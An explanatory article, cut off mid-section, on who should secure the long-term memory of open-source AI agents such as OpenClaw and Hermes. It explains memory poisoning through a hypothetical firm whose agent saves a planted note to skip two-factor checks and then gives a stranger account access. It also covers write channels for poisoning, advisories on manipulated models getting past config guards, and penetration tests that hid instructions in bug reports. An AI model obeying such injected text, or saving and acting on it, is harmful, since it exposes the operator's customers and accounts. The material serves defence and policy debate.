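# Who is responsible for securing the memory of open-source AI agents

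## How open-source agents remember, and who builds and runs them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a command line. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, such as the user's preferences, facts about a project and methods that worked before. The notes spare people from repeating themselves, but an outsider who gets a false statement into them may steer the agent weeks later, in a conversation the outsider never sees. Security researchers call this attack memory poisoning.

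A company that builds an agent, hosts it and sells access to it controls every part of the agent's memory. With an open-source agent, several parties share the work. A project, often with unpaid contributors, publishes the code. Other projects supply components, an AI company supplies the model, and a person or firm that wrote none of it installs the result and connects it to real accounts. Projects, researchers and regulators disagree about who must secure the memory.

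### What a framework adds to a model

A language model takes in text and returns text. Ordinary use does not change its parameters, the numbers set during training, so the model alone carries nothing from one conversation to the next. The software that turns a model into an agent is called an agent framework, or harness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the harness in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as the layer that manages prompts, access to tools and multi-step work. The hosting company Cloudflare says a harness usually handles prompt construction, including memory and retrieved context. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* also counts the operational configuration as part of the harness. By that definition, the project that wrote the code and whoever chose the settings both made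 the harness.

In a typical step, an agent's framework combines the standing instructions (the system prompt), the recent conversation, some content from memory and the user's latest request into one run of text and sends it to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the framework runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the choice of action as a_t = π(o_t, m_t, Q), where the action at step t depends on three separate inputs, which are what the agent observes (o_t), what it retrieves from memory (m_t) and the task (Q).

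OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are two open-source agents that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). The project became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, took its present name in January 2026 and gathered more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. The AI company Nous Research releases Hermes Agent under the MIT licence.

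### What an agent keeps, and for how long

Short-term memory is the text in the model's context window during a single run. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines long-term memory as information that persists across sessions outside the model and returns to the context when it is relevant. Hu and colleagues point out that a single store can serve both purposes, and that the difference comes from when the agent writes to it and reads from it.

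The simplest memory store is a plain text file. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes one file for lasting facts and decisions and an optional one for the user's preferences, both of which load at the start of a session. It also describes dated daily notes that the agent can search. Hermes has two files, which hold at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the framework copies both into the system prompt when a session begins. Anyone with access to the machine can open such files in a text editor.

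Databases hold larger volumes of data. Hermes keeps every past conversation in a database that the agent can search by keyword. A vector index represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together and a search can find a note whose wording differs from the question. OpenClaw combines vector and keyword search by default. Saved state is a snapshot from which an agent can resume interrupted work. Cloudflare's service, for example, stores sessions and recovers an agent's workspace from copies of its file system. Some agents also write down procedures, usually called skills, which are step-by-step instructions that the agent loads when a matching task comes up.

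Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as preferences and policies. Experience memory records past actions and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, and Dash and colleagues consider it the most damaging place for a false entry because the agent carries out what it finds there. They credit the scheme to Hu and colleagues, who divide memory slightly differently, into factual, experiential and working memory. Real files mix the types. The notes file in Hermes, for example, can name the machine's operating system, hold a diary entry about a finished task and describe a workaround for a faulty tool.

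### A false preference at a small firm

A hypothetical ten-person firm rents tools to builders. One employee has installed an open-source agent on an office computer and left most settings at their defaults. The agent reads web pages and customer e-mail, drafts replies, and can reset a customer's login once the customer has confirmed a code from their phone, which is the second factor in a two-factor check.

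The employee asks the agent to summarise a web page about account recovery. A sentence that someone planted in the page makes the agent save a note that the user prefers to skip two-factor checks, though nobody at the firm has said so. Three weeks later, a stranger posing as a customer writes in to ask for a reset. The agent loads its notes, skips the two-factor check and gives the stranger access to the account.

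Dash and colleagues give the example of a web page that makes an agent store this preference, after which later sessions skip the check. The attacker in their study cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the agent's user, and does not know which model the agent runs on. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. The study does not cover memory stores shared by several users, which a small firm may well have.

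Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or document that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The Frontier Model Forum traces it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into a memory store so that it influences later sessions. The planted sentence at the firm was both, because it was an injection that caused the agent to save a note. But memory can also be poisoned without an instruction. In another example from Dash and colleagues, a document on network administration describes re-entering passwords at an outside address as standard procedure. The agent saves this as the network's policy, although the document contained no instruction to save anything.

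### Four routes into long-term memory

Dash and colleagues describe a memory system as a triple (S, W, R), where S is the store, W is a write function that turns material in the context into a memory update, and R is a retrieval function that returns stored entries in answer to a query. They focus on W and find four channels, which they distinguish by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

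The first channel is an explicit instruction. Someone tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it without further reasoning. OpenClaw's documentation recommends this to users as the ordinary way to save a preference. This is a risk when the instruction comes from a page or an e-mail, as it did at the firm. In a less obvious variant, the planted text tells the agent to save something only if the user gives a reply they are likely to give anyway, such as "yes".

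In the second channel, the model saves incoming material without a specific request if it fits a standing policy in the system prompt, such as keeping anything relevant or important. Nous Research tells Hermes users that the agent saves preferences, corrections, conventions and facts about its environment without being asked. A page could have exploited this at the firm by stating, in the tone of a help article, that accounts of this kind need no second check.

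Compaction is the third channel. When a long conversation fills the context window, the framework has the model condense it, and some of what survives goes into long-term memory. Reaching the limit or ending the session triggers the write, while the summarising prompt and the model's judgement of what matters determine the content. By default, OpenClaw runs a silent extra turn before compacting, in which the agent saves important points to the daily note. The model can mistake repetition for importance at this stage. If the claim that the second check was optional had appeared in the web page and several e-mails in the same long session, it would have been more likely to survive.

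In the fourth channel, the agent finishes a task, recognises that the steps could be reused and saves them as a skill. A new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user triggers the write, and the agent decides what it contains. Nous Research notes that Hermes may offer to save its approach after it solves a complex problem. At the firm, the agent might have handled one reset by following the shortened steps on the page, met no error and saved those steps as its method for account recovery. If the employee had asked for the skill, Dash and colleagues would class the write under the first channel, because the request would have both triggered the write and defined its content.

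Material can also pass through these channels in sequence. In OpenClaw's current design, most material first goes into the daily notes, and a scheduled background pass later adds selected items to the file that loads at every session. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* says this pass excludes anything with an untrusted origin. The same page describes a gap that fits the firm's case: when the owner asks the agent to read a web page, text the agent derives from it is given the owner's level of trust. A later OpenClaw page says the software now marks such text as untrusted for memory, though a tool with the right access can still write to the files directly. Whether the firm's agent would have kept the false note may therefore depend on the version it was running.

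### Why one write is enough

An ordinary prompt injection works only while it is in the agent's context, so it ends with the session unless the agent reads the same page again. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write, because the framework then brings the content back in later sessions. Hermes does this through the system prompt of every new session, and OpenClaw does it at session start or through a search, depending on the file.

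Once saved to the memory file, a stranger's sentence from a web page also reads as a preference of the user. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track provenance, the record of where an entry came from. The page itself may have since changed or disappeared, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a flawed premise long after the original source is gone. An agent that refines its own skills may also treat each run without an error as confirmation of a bad step and build later revisions around it.

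A stored entry does not always take effect. The agent has to retrieve it in a session where it matters, and if the file is small, the next cleanup may remove it. Dash and colleagues measured how often entries were written and how often they were later used, and the rates differed widely between OpenClaw and Hermes.

### The parties and what each controls

The Frontier Model Forum observes that the actors around an agent differ in their access to its layers and their control over them. For an open-source agent, it helps to distinguish six parties. Here, a library is a component that a framework builds on, such as a database client or a module that saves agent state. A maintainer is whoever controls a project's code, releases and security fixes. The operator is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs the agent.

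| Party | What it can normally see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text that reaches its servers; nothing if the operator runs a downloaded model | How readily the model obeys instructions inside documents |
| Framework author | Its own code and the bug reports that arrive | The write policy, the approval steps, what loads at session start, the default settings |
| Library maintainer | Its own code and the bug reports that arrive | How the store saves and returns entries, and which details it can record with them |
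| Packager or host | The version and settings it supplies; on a hosted service, possibly the stored files | Default configuration, timing of updates, isolation, backups |
| Operator | Settings, memory files and whatever logs exist | Which accounts and tools the agent reaches, who may use it, the content of the memory |
| End user | The conversation and any notices in it | Requests, confirmations and corrections |

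Whoever writes the code that decides what enters an agent's memory usually cannot see that memory. The framework author, for example, will never read the firm's notes file. The firm can read the file at any time but may not know it exists. Because the source is open, the firm could in principle rewrite the write path, the steps between reading content and saving it, but a ten-person tool-hire business is unlikely to have anyone who can do this.

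Component suppliers describe the division of responsibility in their own documentation. *Memory security best practices*, from Zep, which sells a memory service, states that Zep stores and retrieves context while the customer's application decides what enters memory and how the model receives it. Responsibility for OpenClaw's parts is also divided among several parties. Suwansathit and colleagues count seven components. One is an outside model provider, which the operator can replace. Another loads skills from a public registry and trusts them as much as it trusts the operator, so someone outside the project can shape the agent's behaviour by writing a skill. One person can also hold more than one role. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home is both operator and end user, whereas the customers of a firm that runs one have a stake in the agent's memory but no access to it.

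Open-source licences usually disclaim warranty and liability. The MIT licence, under which Hermes is released, provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for damage arising from its use. Such clauses define what the authors promise to people who download the code for free, but do not settle which duties a statute may impose or what users may reasonably expect of a careful project.

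### Where someone could have stopped it

The firm lost the account through a sequence of events, and at each point somebody had the means to interrupt it.

1. Before installation, the firm could have decided that an agent which reads strangers' e-mail should not be able to reset logins.
2. When the page arrived, the framework could have marked its text as external, and a better-trained model might have summarised the planted sentence without acting on it.
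3. At the write decision, the policy in the system prompt could have ruled out saving preferences that come from anyone but the user.
4. Between the decision and the disk, the framework could have held the note for approval. Hermes has such a gate, which is off by default, and Nous Research's *Skills System* describes one for skills that likewise applies only if the operator has turned it on. Hermes also scans new memory entries for known attack patterns, but an innocent-looking preference may match none of them.
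5. Just after the save, a notice could have alerted the employee. When Hermes saves something in its background review, it shows a short line in the chat, which by default does not include the content of the note.
6. During the three weeks that followed, anyone at the firm could have opened the file and read it. A store that recorded the page's address beside the entry would have made the note look odd at once.
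7. At the start of the later session, the framework could have kept entries of outside or unknown origin out of the prompt.
8. At the reset, the account system could have demanded the code regardless of what the agent's notes contained. OpenClaw's documentation cautions that memory does not enforce policy and refers operators to approval settings and sandboxing, the confinement of an agent to a closed-off environment, for hard limits.
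9. After the first loss, a log that linked the reset to the note, and the note to the page, could have prevented a second. The firm would then have had to delete the note along with any skill or summary that had absorbed it. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), which the project accepted on 25 August, conceded that its built-in memory could not yet guarantee a purge of everything derived from a given source.

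## The view that the operator must secure the memory

The firm could have acted without anyone's help at several of those points, from the choice of accounts to the three weeks in which the note lay unread. One view therefore holds that whoever installs and runs an agent must secure its memory, while the people who publish the code owe the operator accurate documentation and a fix when a stated protection fails. OpenClaw's maintainers take this position in their documentation and security policy.

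### One trusted operator per gateway

The gateway is the part of OpenClaw that authenticates callers, applies the rules on tools and routes each message to a conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as of 8 September 2026, the maintainers support one trust boundary per gateway. Software treats every person and file inside a trust boundary as trustworthy. The boundary may contain a single operator or a team whose members trust one another.

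Anyone who can change the gateway's settings or other files in its state folder counts as a trusted operator, even if the owner didn't intend to give them that role.

OpenClaw does not firmly separate conversations within the boundary. Each conversation has a session key, a label the gateway uses to route messages, but the key can't be used to verify who sent them. The maintainers regard it as expected behaviour if one operator can read another's conversations on the same gateway. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every agent on the gateway. Operators can restrict this access and give colleagues roles with fewer powers, but OpenClaw describes those roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation".

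Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so people who do not trust each other need separate gateways, and ideally separate operating-system accounts or machines. A business that hosts agents for several customers should run an isolated gateway for each customer.

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* allows a company-shared agent if the users trust each other and the agent does only business work, so the firm's ten employees could share one gateway on those terms. The policy also recommends a dedicated machine with dedicated accounts. An office computer whose browser is also logged in to somebody's personal accounts would not meet that recommendation. The firm's customers are outside the boundary even though their e-mails reach the agent. The maintainers tell operators to treat material arriving through automatic connections, such as the one for Gmail, as untrusted.

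### What does not count as a vulnerability

The maintainers keep the policy in SECURITY.md in the project's GitHub repository, openclaw/openclaw. The third-party package moe-reference 1.3.6 reproduces an undated version of it, written after release 2026.2.22. That version lists eighteen kinds of report that the maintainers consider out of scope, two of which directly concern memory.

One exclusion covers reports of attacks that require write access to trusted local state, including MEMORY.md, the file of lasting facts, and the dated notes beside it. The maintainers reason that anyone who can edit these files has already crossed the operator boundary. For example, they would reject a report that the memory search returns hostile content an attacker wrote into a notes file, because they consider a search that returns what the file contains to be working as intended.

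The other exclusion covers attacks that consist only of prompt injection. To qualify, a report must show that the injected text got past a control such as authentication, tool policy or the sandbox. Making the agent do something the operator had already permitted is not enough.

Much of the remaining list follows the same reasoning. The maintainers reject reports that claim only that a plugin misbehaved after a trusted operator installed it, or that a setting with "dangerous" in its name weakened the defaults. Although the project does not treat excluded problems as vulnerabilities, the maintainers may still fix some of them as hardening, meaning extra protection that no stated boundary requires. OpenClaw's work on marking the origin of memories has continued alongside these exclusions.

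OpenClaw added the memory clause in February 2026. In release 2026.2.12, it excluded only exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and prompt injection attacks. By release 2026.2.21, the maintainers had also excluded gateways shared by people who do not trust each other. A ten-line change, *docs(security): clarify workspace memory trust boundary*, then added the exclusion for memory files and the reasoning behind it. OpenClaw included the exclusion in release 2026.2.22.

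The clause on prompt injection in OpenClaw's *Security Policy* at first covered all such attacks, so a maintainer could have used it to dismiss even an injection that defeated the sandbox. A later version limits the clause to attacks that do not bypass a boundary. It also describes the model as "not a trusted principal", which means that the software should not treat a request as authorised merely because the model made it.

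The maintainers also changed their description of who may share a gateway. On 10 March, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) assumed a personal assistant with a single user. By 8 July, they described group chats and use by several people as supported, provided that the users trust each other, but the design still did not include isolation between hostile users. A 2 July advisory about a credential leak, listed in GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), repeated that authenticated operators and installed plugins are trusted.

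### Help for the operator

A project that gives operators this much responsibility also has to tell them how to meet it. OpenClaw's *Security* calls the software's defaults conservative. In an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent, and group chats must be on an approved list. The maintainers document some exceptions, including container images, which listen on an exposed address unless the operator changes the setting.

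Operators can run a built-in command, `openclaw security audit`, to check whether their installation has drifted from a safe configuration. Each finding has an identifier and a severity, which can be higher when the gateway is open to remote connections. Several checks concern the folder that holds the agent's state. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists a folder that any user of the machine can write to as a critical finding, and one that a group can write to or that others can read as a warning. The command can correct these permissions. It also warns about older models but doesn't block them.

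When the audit finds several problems, OpenClaw advises operators to deal first with any agent that has tools and accepts messages from anyone. According to an unofficial guide, *security audit command reference*, the audit's `--deep` option scans the code of installed plugins and skills, and its `--fix` option makes repairs before the audit runs.

### The case for the operator's duty

The operator is in the best position to judge which memories are acceptable, because it knows what the accounts contain, who writes to the agent and how much harm a mistake would do. A remembered preference for skipping two-factor checks is dangerous at a firm where strangers ask for login resets, but may be a sensible convenience on a developer's test system with invented customers. A framework author cannot tell from the code which situation applies. OpenClaw's trust model also depends on such knowledge,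 because only the members of a team can say whether they trust each other.

The operator also controls the machine. A maintainer can publish a fix but cannot install it on an operator's computer, remove a former employee's account or restore last week's notes from a backup. A program also cannot reliably protect a file from someone who can alter the program. If OpenClaw digitally signed MEMORY.md, an intruder with full control of the host could change the code that checks the signature. The exclusion for local state therefore makes good sense for human intruders with that level of control.

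*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) makes a more general argument from promise theory, an account of how independent parties cooperate. The theory starts from the premise that nobody can make a promise on another party's behalf. From this Burgess derives the Downstream Principle, under which the receiver has the last choice in any supply chain and can refuse an offer or arrange a second supplier. On this view, a user who accepts a tool's terms, commercial or open-source, becomes responsible for using it safely, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for what the agent does, though Burgess allows that negligence could shift the balance of blame.

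The principle depends on the receiver having a real chance to refuse, but nobody at the firm saw the false note before the agent saved it. Burgess also makes the agent's integrator responsible for deciding whether to act on the model's output. With an open-source agent, the framework author wrote the procedure for that decision and the operator runs it, so either could be responsible under the principle.

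Warranty disclaimers such as the one in the MIT licence also support the operator's duty. Whatever their legal effect, they express a moral position. The author took no payment and left everyone free to inspect the code, change it or not use it. Demanding that the author guarantee every installation would add a condition to the gift that the author had expressly refused.

Unpaid maintainers also cannot act as insurers. An insurance company inspects a property, sets conditions, collects a premium and may refuse cover. The maintainers of a free agent have no way to learn that one copy now resets customer logins at a tool-hire business, and they collect no money to cover a loss there. OpenClaw's maintainers describe the project as "a labor of love" with no bug bounty programme and no budget for paid reports. They require reproduction steps and evidence of impact from anyone who reports a flaw,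 which they say is because AI scanners generate so many findings. If every successful prompt injection counted as a vulnerability, they would receive many reports about a weakness in language models that they cannot repair. The argument is weaker when a company publishes the framework, as Nous Research does with Hermes.

### What commercial providers ask of their users

Companies that sell AI tools also place responsibility on the user. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. Two researchers independently classified the documents' clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegated use, using versions last accessed on 12 February 2026. The providers generally give users rights to the tools' output and hold users responsible for its correctness, legality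 and consequences.

The clauses vary in severity. OpenAI requires users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic puts use of its services at the user's sole risk and caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Its terms also cover "Actions", which include manipulating software, so the disclaimer extends beyond generated text. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to indemnify them, that is, to cover their losses from certain claims. OpenAI indemnifies some business customers, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

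Treude's findings show that contracts in this market commonly make users responsible. They are weaker evidence that this is fair, since the providers drafted the terms. They also complicate the argument from free software. Companies that charge for their products disclaim responsibility much as volunteers do, so the absence of payment cannot be the whole justification. The study covers coding tools and did not examine memory separately.

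Treude considers this allocation of responsibility coherent when a person closely supervises an assistant, but less adequate when an agent carries out many steps alone. Under the terms, everything the agent does counts as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent decided on its own. Product interfaces rarely show these obligations, and a developer may see them only when creating an account. The employee at the firm could easily have installed an agent without learning that its memory needed inspection.

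*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a preprint from August that was revised in September, takes up Treude's work. It compares providers' terms with product documentation and platform controls, using 121 archived items that include 18 policy documents from seven providers. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but its documentation describes a feature that evaluates a proposed code change against criteria the user set earlier and records the result as an approval.

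Farrag and Saber acknowledge that, on an ordinary reading of the contract, the user remains responsible after handing over the evaluation. But it is hard to prove whether the user performed the required check. The platform produces the same approval whether a person or the software made the judgement, and the two researchers found no record of the user's check in the collected documentation. A duty to review an agent's memory runs into a similar problem, because a preference in a plain notes file looks the same whether the employee dictated it, checked it or never saw it.

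### When the agent writes the hostile note

OpenClaw's rule on memory files concerns who may edit them. It helps against a dishonest colleague or a thief who has the unlocked computer. At the firm, however, the stranger who planted the sentence never touched the computer. The agent wrote the note itself, using the permission it needed to have a memory. Even if the folder's permissions were correct and passed the audit, the false preference would still load in the next session.

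The security company Palo Alto Networks warned of this route in a blog post, *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. The post described fragments of untrusted input that look harmless separately, enter long-term memory and later combine into instructions. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in such warnings. But Dash and colleagues measured successful writes in both OpenClaw and Hermes.

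OpenClaw's maintainers treat memory files as trusted operator state but do not treat the model as a trusted principal. These assumptions conflict because the model determines much of what goes into those files. Unless something in the write path prevents it, a stranger's text that the agent saves to memory is trusted as if it came from the operator.

If a researcher reported the firm's case as a vulnerability, the exclusion for prompt injection would probably rule it out, because the agent used only the tools and permissions it already had. The exclusion for local state might not apply, because the attacker needed no write access of their own.

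The maintainers have been stricter about settings. OpenClaw has a tool that lets the agent change the gateway's configuration, with a guard that stops the model from changing certain settings. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (April 2026) describes a way around this guard, which the maintainers rated medium severity and fixed in version 2026.4.20 by protecting more settings. The list of protected settings was still incomplete. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), a manipulated model could still save unsafe changes to command execution, credential forwarding, memory indexing and other settings, and these changes survived a restart. In version 2026.4.23 the maintainers replaced the list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. They rated this second flaw high severity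 even though only the owner's sessions had the tool, and one reason they gave was that the model is untrusted.

| Who makes the lasting change | Change to protected settings | Change to memory files |
|---|---|---|
| A person with write access to the host | Trusted operator; out of scope | Trusted operator; out of scope |
| A model acting on injected text | A vulnerability if the change gets past the guard | Out of scope unless the attack also bypasses a stated boundary |

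The difference in the bottom row has a practical reason. An agent seldom needs to change its network settings, so a short list of permitted changes barely inconveniences the user. But it writes to memory constantly, and no fixed list could cover every useful note. Still, the advisories show that OpenClaw's maintainers will treat a lasting change by a manipulated model as a flaw in their software, even on a machine that belongs entirely to the operator. Ownership of the host therefore does not by itself determine who must secure the write path.

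### Limiting what a manipulated model can do

OpenClaw's maintainers assume that someone can manipulate the language model. In their trust model, they tell operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to consider the language model last, so that manipulating it does limited damage. This is the maintainers' best reply to the problem of self-written memories. At the firm, an agent that could not reset logins would have done no harm however the attacker had worded the planted sentence, and a filter on new memories could not guarantee that.

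The reply is less convincing when the agent can cause harm through its ordinary work. If the false note had contained a wrong bank account number for customers' deposits, the agent could have copied it into a message it was allowed to draft, and a sandbox would not have blocked it. The firm would have had to rely on an employee who knew the right number and read each draft carefully.

Memory also makes it harder to limit agents' access by dividing work among them. An operator might let one agent read web pages and let only another act on accounts. That division fails if both load the same notes, because a false note the first agent saves from a web page will later guide the second, so the operator has to separate the memories as well as the tools.

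OpenClaw's defaults also leave the operator to set many of these limits. They are strict about unknown senders, but the sandbox is off, and in the default set-up for a single trusted operator the agent can run commands on the host without approval. The maintainers say they chose this intentionally for the user's convenience. Their argument therefore assumes an operator who reads the guidance and tightens the settings, and how many do so is an empirical question. Even a careful operator can review only what the framework records.

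## The view that framework authors and maintainers must ship safe memory

The framework's authors made decisions that affected what the hire firm could have found in its notes file. Another view is therefore that these authors have the main duty, and that an agent's memory should be reasonably safe with its default settings.

### The argument from secure design

The argument comes from general software security. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partners in six other countries set it out in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). CISA calls a product secure by design if its makers designed it from the start to protect customers against attackers. A product is secure by default if it resists common attacks as delivered, with no extra charge or steps for the user.

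A fix made in the framework, rather than at one firm, can protect everyone who installs it. CISA recommends web frameworks that automatically escape user input, converting characters a browser would run as code into plain text. A site built on such a framework resists injected code even if its developer has never heard of this kind of attack. An agent framework that held every preference derived from a web page until the user approved it might have protected the hire firm in the same way.

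However, a fix in the framework protects only operators who install the new version. Such fixes also work less well for memory than they have for the web. Browser code follows a fixed grammar, so a program can neutralise it reliably, but a language model does not keep instructions and data apart. A framework fix can therefore make false memories rarer but cannot rule them out.

The argument also assumes that most operators keep the default settings. CISA reasons that IT staff are often overloaded and have little time to learn what each security setting does, so customers should not have to deal with complex configuration. It compares built-in protection to the seat belts in a new car. The assumption is plausible for the hire firm, which probably has no IT staff, but CISA gives no figures to support it.

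### The cheapest preventer

The remaining step in the argument comes from the economics of accidents. *Guido Calabresi on Torts* (Pardolesi and Tassone) describes the legal scholar's proposal to place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider" instead of asking who was at fault, in order to minimise the total cost of accidents and their prevention. *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider* (Rosenzweig, 2013) applies the idea to software through the example of a railway whose sparks set fire to hay. If spark arrestors would cost the railway $100,000 and one farmer could avoid the fires for $1,000, the farmer should act. If more than 100 farmers would each have to spend $1,000, the railway should install the arrestors.

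The comparison for an agent framework can take the form of an inequality. Let F be the cost of building a protection into the framework and n the number of installations. Let c be what an average operator would pay to get the same protection alone, and u the usefulness that operator loses because the built-in version does not fit its case exactly. Protection upstream is cheaper when

F/n + u < c.

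For a popular framework, F/n is small, so the answer depends mostly on whether u is less than c. At the hire firm c is high, because it would have to pay someone to rewrite the write path. A developer who runs an agent on invented data needs no protection, so c may be close to zero, and even a small inconvenience would exceed it.

Rosenzweig suspects that software writers can prevent harm at lower cost, but he calls this an empirical question and lists slower innovation among the possible costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa point out in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither can see the other's costs, they cannot predict whom a court will hold responsible, so the rule may fail to produce the cheapest precautions. A framework author who never meets the operators is in this position.

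A duty of care also requires that the author could have foreseen the harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that neither the developer nor the user can predict the exact steps by which an agent will cause harm. Yao accepts that failures may still be foreseeable as a class, which is enough to establish some duty but not to divide the fault. Memory poisoning is now a well-documented class of failure. Yao's proposed standard for developers includes forensic logging, which records enough for investigators to reconstruct what the agent did.

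### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

Even companies with paid security staff may not have solved these problems. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, that the paper's IBM Research team carried out on proprietary agents in 2025.

One of the products is an agent that helps developers fix bugs on GitHub. When a repository's owner tags a bug report, the agent reads it, looks for the faulty code and can propose a change. The testers found that someone who could only open bug reports could steer the agent. They hid instructions in the report's formatting, so the owner saw harmless text while the model received the instructions. When a report contradicted the code, the agent often treated the report as correct. The developers had restricted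 the agent to approved commands, but some of those could start other commands, and the testers gained control of the environment the agent ran in. From there they could reach stored copies of other repositories that used the agent.

The other product let users assemble chatbots from ready-made tools. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before deploying a chatbot. The testers ran arbitrary code on the provider's servers. They also found that stored data persisted from one session's container to the next, so one user might obtain data left by another. Eykholt and colleagues did not attack a memory store directly, and this finding is the closest their tests came to agent memory.

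Both development teams had relied on the user for protection. The GitHub assistant's team told the testers that anyone who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Such consent means little if the owner cannot see the instructions. Asking users to approve memories would have the same weakness if they were shown a summary instead of the full entry.

Tests of two products cannot show how common such flaws are, and the IBM team ran no matching tests on open-source agents. But the results are evidence against the idea that stricter internal review is enough to make an agent safe.

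Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code from February 2026. They credit its maintainers with layered defences but consider the permission lists hard to use. The lists apply at the level of the whole installation, an agent, a session and a tool, and complex rules determine which one prevails. A user may weaken a protection by mistake, and an automated audit may miss the error because the policy is valid, even though it does not match what the user meant.

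They conclude that securing agents now takes more expertise than typical developers or users have. They argue that researchers should supply "plug-and-play" tools, such as hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call from the program, rather than only telling developers to write secure software. A volunteer could then add a protection without becoming an expert in prompt injection.

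This is a goal, and good tools for it are still scarce. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) surveys proposals for runtime monitors and for firewalls that control what agents send and receive, and judges none of them mature enough for confident use. A sandbox would not have caught the hire firm's note either. The position of a component also matters. In the tests reported in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a filter on what the agent retrieved from memory worked, while a guardrail on its tools did not reduce how often it ran dangerous tools.

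### An audit of three frameworks

Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology examined whether frameworks already contain protections of this kind. Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, split each of an agent's steps into perception (P), reasoning (B) and execution (E), with the observation o_t and the memory m_t as inputs:

Φ(o_t, m_t) = E(B(P(o_t), m_t)).

Another function then writes the outcome to memory, where it influences the next round. Each stage may work correctly on its own, but if nothing checks what passes between stages, one bad input can pass through the whole loop and be saved to memory. Hossain and colleagues propose six principles for checking those transitions and use them to audit LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three widely used frameworks for building agents.

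| Principle | What it requires | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reasoning and execution | A policy check between the model's plan and any action | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Capability scoping | Limits per session on tools, parameters, rates and duration | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Memory integrity | A validity test before anything enters long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
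| Validation between layers | Security checks at every transition as well as at the input | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Authenticated communication | Verifiable credentials on messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Runtime monitoring | Automatic detection of unusual behaviour, followed by containment | Optional | Optional | Optional |

"Optional" means a developer has to configure the protection, and even then the coverage is often partial. No framework had any of the six protections switched on by default. Two raters scored each of the 18 combinations, and their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

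The OpenAI kit failed on memory in the audit because it has no memory layer of its own. OpenAI provides no check on a layer that a developer adds, but the kit itself contains no unsafe memory, so the audit's row on memory is less damning than it looks. The audit records whether a mechanism exists, not how well it works, and it does not cover OpenClaw or Hermes. Nous Research lists several protections in Hermes, including approval for dangerous commands, scanning of project files for injected instructions and isolation between sessions.

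*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks coding agents and agent platforms for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. It judges 65 to be missing, most of them protections, and describes memory poisoning as tampering with a store that has no integrity protection. The protections that are present came "mostly as advice rather than enforcement". In experiments on three coding agents, a file write that the file tool refused could still go through the command line. An operator who turns on a check in one tool may therefore leave another path to the same file open, and closing every path requires changes to the agent's design.

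### A false policy note in a benefits office

Hossain and colleagues then built a simulated benefits agent on LangChain. It approved a claim if the applicant's income was below $40,000 and the household had more than two members. In each run of 40 claims, the researchers inserted one false note into memory at the eleventh claim, to the effect that low-income applicants from Region B should be refused. The experiment measures what a false note does once it is in memory, not how often an outsider could insert one.

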